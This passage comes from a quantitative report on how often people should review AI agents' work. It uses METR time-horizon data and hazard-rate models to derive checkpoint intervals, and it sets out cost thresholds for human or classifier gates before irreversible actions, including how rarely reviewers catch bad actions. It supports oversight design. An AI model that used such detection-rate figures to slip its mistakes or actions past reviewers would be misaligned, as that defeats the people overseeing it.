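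Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. The objection is strong for work like issuing refunds, where nobody would accept an agent that gets half of them wrong. It is weaker for programming with good automatic tests, because an agent that succeeds half the time can still save a lot of work if the tests catch its failures.

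METR's tasks are also easier to supervise than most jobs. They are self-contained, and Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a single mistake has serious consequences in very few of them. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark with data from inside two AI companies. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's data give 80% horizons 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

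Some of this difference probably comes from how people estimate task length. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than the people whose work METR times. A task that METR rates at two hours might then count as 12 minutes inside a company. This adjustment would still leave a three- to fourfold gap, and Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations.

Anthropic's claim is plausible for programming with good tests, where little is lost if a longer run fails. Anthropic's staff intervened less as the agent's success rate rose. But OpenAI's researchers still intervened in more than half of successful tasks of four to eight hours, and the contrast between five hours and 42 minutes adds very little support for the claim.

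### From a time horizon to a failure rate

To set an interval, a team needs the agent's success rate on pieces of work much shorter than the 50% horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple way to calculate it. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of task length, however far it has got. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance:

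success = 2^(−t/T50)

where t is the task length and T50 is the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday's has a 25% chance of completing both. Ord suggested that long tasks may consist of many small ones, and that an agent fails the whole task if it fails any of them.

For a 12-hour horizon, this predicts 80% success on tasks of 3.9 hours and 99% on tasks of about 10 minutes. Each additional nine of reliability divides the task length by roughly ten, so 99.9% success would require tasks of about one minute.

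METR's past figures for Opus 4.5 are a useful test of Ord's formula. From the model's 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, the formula predicts 80% success on 93-minute tasks, but METR's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. For 27-minute tasks, the formula predicts a failure rate of about 6%, roughly a third of METR's 20%.

METR reads its 80% horizon off the same curve as its 50% horizon rather than measuring it independently. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so better results on the hardest tasks can lower the 80% horizon even if the model hasn't become worse at anything.

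Ord has since abandoned the constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Ord accepts this conclusion in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The new curve raises t/T50 to a power of about 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for humans. The table uses 0.6 with a 12-hour horizon.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, falling failure rate |
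|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24 hours | 38 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR's curve and Hamilton's fit the data about equally well, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

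The falling failure rate may not describe what happens during a task, either. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent fails 28% of the tasks in the first hour, but only about 9% of those still going in the sixth, because nearly all the hard tasks have already failed. The overall failure rate falls even though the hourly risk of failure on each task stays constant.

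Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a horizon curve can't distinguish between these explanations, and compares repeated runs of the same task instead. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the agent succeeded half the time, two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest, both runs would succeed 50% of the time. The more often runs of the same task have the same outcome, the more of the curve's shape comes from differences between tasks.

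Zhao finds no evidence in METR's data that the failure rate falls within a task. For the five leading models in the older dataset, the rate seems to rise, as it would if early mistakes caused later ones. In the newer dataset, the rise disappears when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times. The preprint also depends on several assumptions that can't be verified with METR's data.

If the failure rate rises during a task, a person should check more often toward the end, and if it falls, more often near the beginning. The evidence doesn't settle which is true, so equal intervals are a reasonable starting point.

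### An interval for work that can be redone

The following calculation is this report's own illustration. It applies to reversible work, such as editing code on a separate branch, and uses Ord's constant rate for simplicity.

Suppose a person reviews the work after every t minutes of task length, and each review takes c minutes. If the agent has made a mistake since the last review, it redoes that whole interval. Mistakes occur at a rate of r = ln 2/T50 per minute, or about one every 1,040 minutes for a 12-hour horizon.

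Reviews cost c/t per minute of work. An interval contains a mistake with a probability of about rt and then costs t minutes to redo, which adds rt per minute of work. The total is therefore about

c/t + rt

Longer intervals reduce the first part and increase the second. The sum is lowest when the two are equal, at

t = √(c/r)

The table assumes a review takes five minutes. The 5, 12 and 66 hours are the low, central and high estimates for Opus 4.6.

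| 50% horizon | Best interval | Chance that an interval fails | Review and rework per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 21 minutes | 21% | 29 minutes |
| 5 hours | 47 minutes | 10% | 13 minutes |
| 12 hours | 72 minutes | 7% | 8 minutes |
| 66 hours | 169 minutes | 3% | 4 minutes |

The square root makes the recommended interval less sensitive to uncertainty in METR's horizon estimate. The horizon varies by a factor of 13 between the second and fourth rows, but the interval varies by a factor of less than four. Reviewing twice or half as often as the formula recommends adds only 25% to the time lost to review and rework. With a 12-hour horizon, a team that reviews every 36 minutes and one that reviews every 144 minutes would both lose about ten minutes an hour, instead of eight at the recommended interval. This may be one reason practitioners haven't settled on an interval.

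Engineers have long used a similar formula to decide how often a large computer should save its state. Young published the basic version in 1974, and Daly refined it in 2006 for cases where crashes are frequent relative to the time a save takes. Young's interval is √(2c/r), where c is the time a save takes and r is the crash rate. With the same numbers as above, it would give 102 minutes instead of 72 for a 12-hour horizon.

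The factor of two is there because a crash stops the computer at once, which loses half an interval of work on average. An agent that misunderstands its instructions usually keeps going until someone notices, so the calculation for human checkpoints assumes that the whole interval is lost.

### Three assumptions that could change the interval

Assuming a constant failure rate probably makes the intervals too long. For Opus 4.5, the rate implied by the 50% horizon gives an interval of 46 minutes, but the rate implied by the 27-minute horizon at 80% success gives 25 minutes. Naam's figures for real tasks would give 19 minutes at OpenAI and 14 at Google. A team with its own records should use the agent's success rate on tasks about as long as the interval it is considering.

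The formula also assumes that errors are independent, so an agent that fails an interval will probably succeed on the second attempt. METR's data suggests that failures often repeat on the same task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which found that all runs of a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

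If an agent can't do part of a job, every attempt at that part will fail, however often someone checks. A checkpoint still limits how much work is lost the first time, but after a second failure the reviewer should change the instructions or take over that part.

Shorter intervals may also prevent fewer failures than the formula implies. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. If the same holds for parts of a longer job, cutting the interval from 30 minutes to 15 will reduce the chance of a mistake in each interval by much less than half.

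Reviewers also have to be able to see the errors. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed only 39% of the hidden defects in finished code. If each review caught 39% of the existing errors, an error would go uncaught until the second or third review on average, and the agent would keep building on it until then. The best interval for a 12-hour horizon would fall from 72 to 45 minutes. This estimate is optimistic, because someone who misses a defect once will probably miss it again. Better tests would help more than additional reviews of the same kind.

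t is task length, the time a person would need for the work, not the agent's run time. If an agent works four times as fast as a person, it completes 72 minutes of task length in 18 minutes. Someone who set a timer for 72 minutes would have almost five hours' worth of human work to review at once.

Agent time may also be much cheaper than human time, but the formula treats a minute of lost work as equal to a minute of reviewing. If lost work cost a tenth as much, the best interval would rise from 72 minutes to 228, which is about 57 minutes of clock time for the same agent. An overnight run can therefore be sensible even if it has a good chance of failing, when computing is cheap and the tests are strong.

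### A check before irreversible actions

No interval can make up for an irreversible mistake. Suppose an agent takes harmful irreversible actions at a rate of q per minute, each costing H. The cost per minute becomes

c/t + rt + qH

The last part doesn't contain t, so reviewing more often won't reduce it. (An early review can sometimes prevent an irreversible action indirectly, by catching the misunderstanding that would have led to it.)

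The useful question is whether to place a check, or gate, immediately before the action. A gate is worth its cost when

p × d × H > c

where p is the chance that the action is bad, d is the share of bad actions the reviewer catches, H is the harm, and c is the cost of one check. Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad and a check takes one minute. For d, the table uses the rates for people (13.6%) and auto mode (89%) from Anthropic's August experiment.

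| Share of bad actions caught | Harm at which the gate pays | Equivalent at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | About 123 hours of loss | $12,300 |
| 89% | About 19 hours of loss | $1,900 |

A newsletter with the wrong price, sent to 10,000 people, would exceed even the higher threshold if it wasted one minute of each reader's time, because that adds up to 167 hours. A mistaken meeting reminder wouldn't exceed either threshold. The second row overstates the harm needed to justify an automatic classifier, which doesn't use a minute of anyone's attention. If each check were equivalent to two seconds of a person's time, the classifier would be justified at about 37 minutes of harm, ignoring the harm from wrongly blocked actions.

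The same calculation shows why approving every action is a poor use of people's time. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If one in 1,000 of those is bad, a person who approves every call will see one bad irreversible action per 125,000 calls. At a 13.6% detection rate and one minute per check, such an action would have to do more than about 15,000 hours' worth of harm to justify the checks. Checking only the irreversible calls brings that threshold back down to 123 hours.

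The detection rate would probably also improve, because people may read rare requests more carefully. If they caught half of the bad actions, the threshold would drop to about 33 hours.

The value of p is the hardest to know. A team that has seen 500 refunds without a bad one still can't rule out a rate of six in 1,000. At that rate, a gate that catches 13.6% of bad refunds would be worthwhile once a bad refund does about 20 hours of harm, instead of 123. A team that isn't sure of p should start with a gate, especially when the harm from one mistake could exceed the time spent on months of checking.

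Sometimes a team can avoid the problem by making the action reversible. If the software holds outgoing emails for two hours, or keeps deleted data for a week, a person can catch a mistake at an ordinary review. The review interval then has to be shorter than the delay, with enough time left to cancel the email or restore the data.
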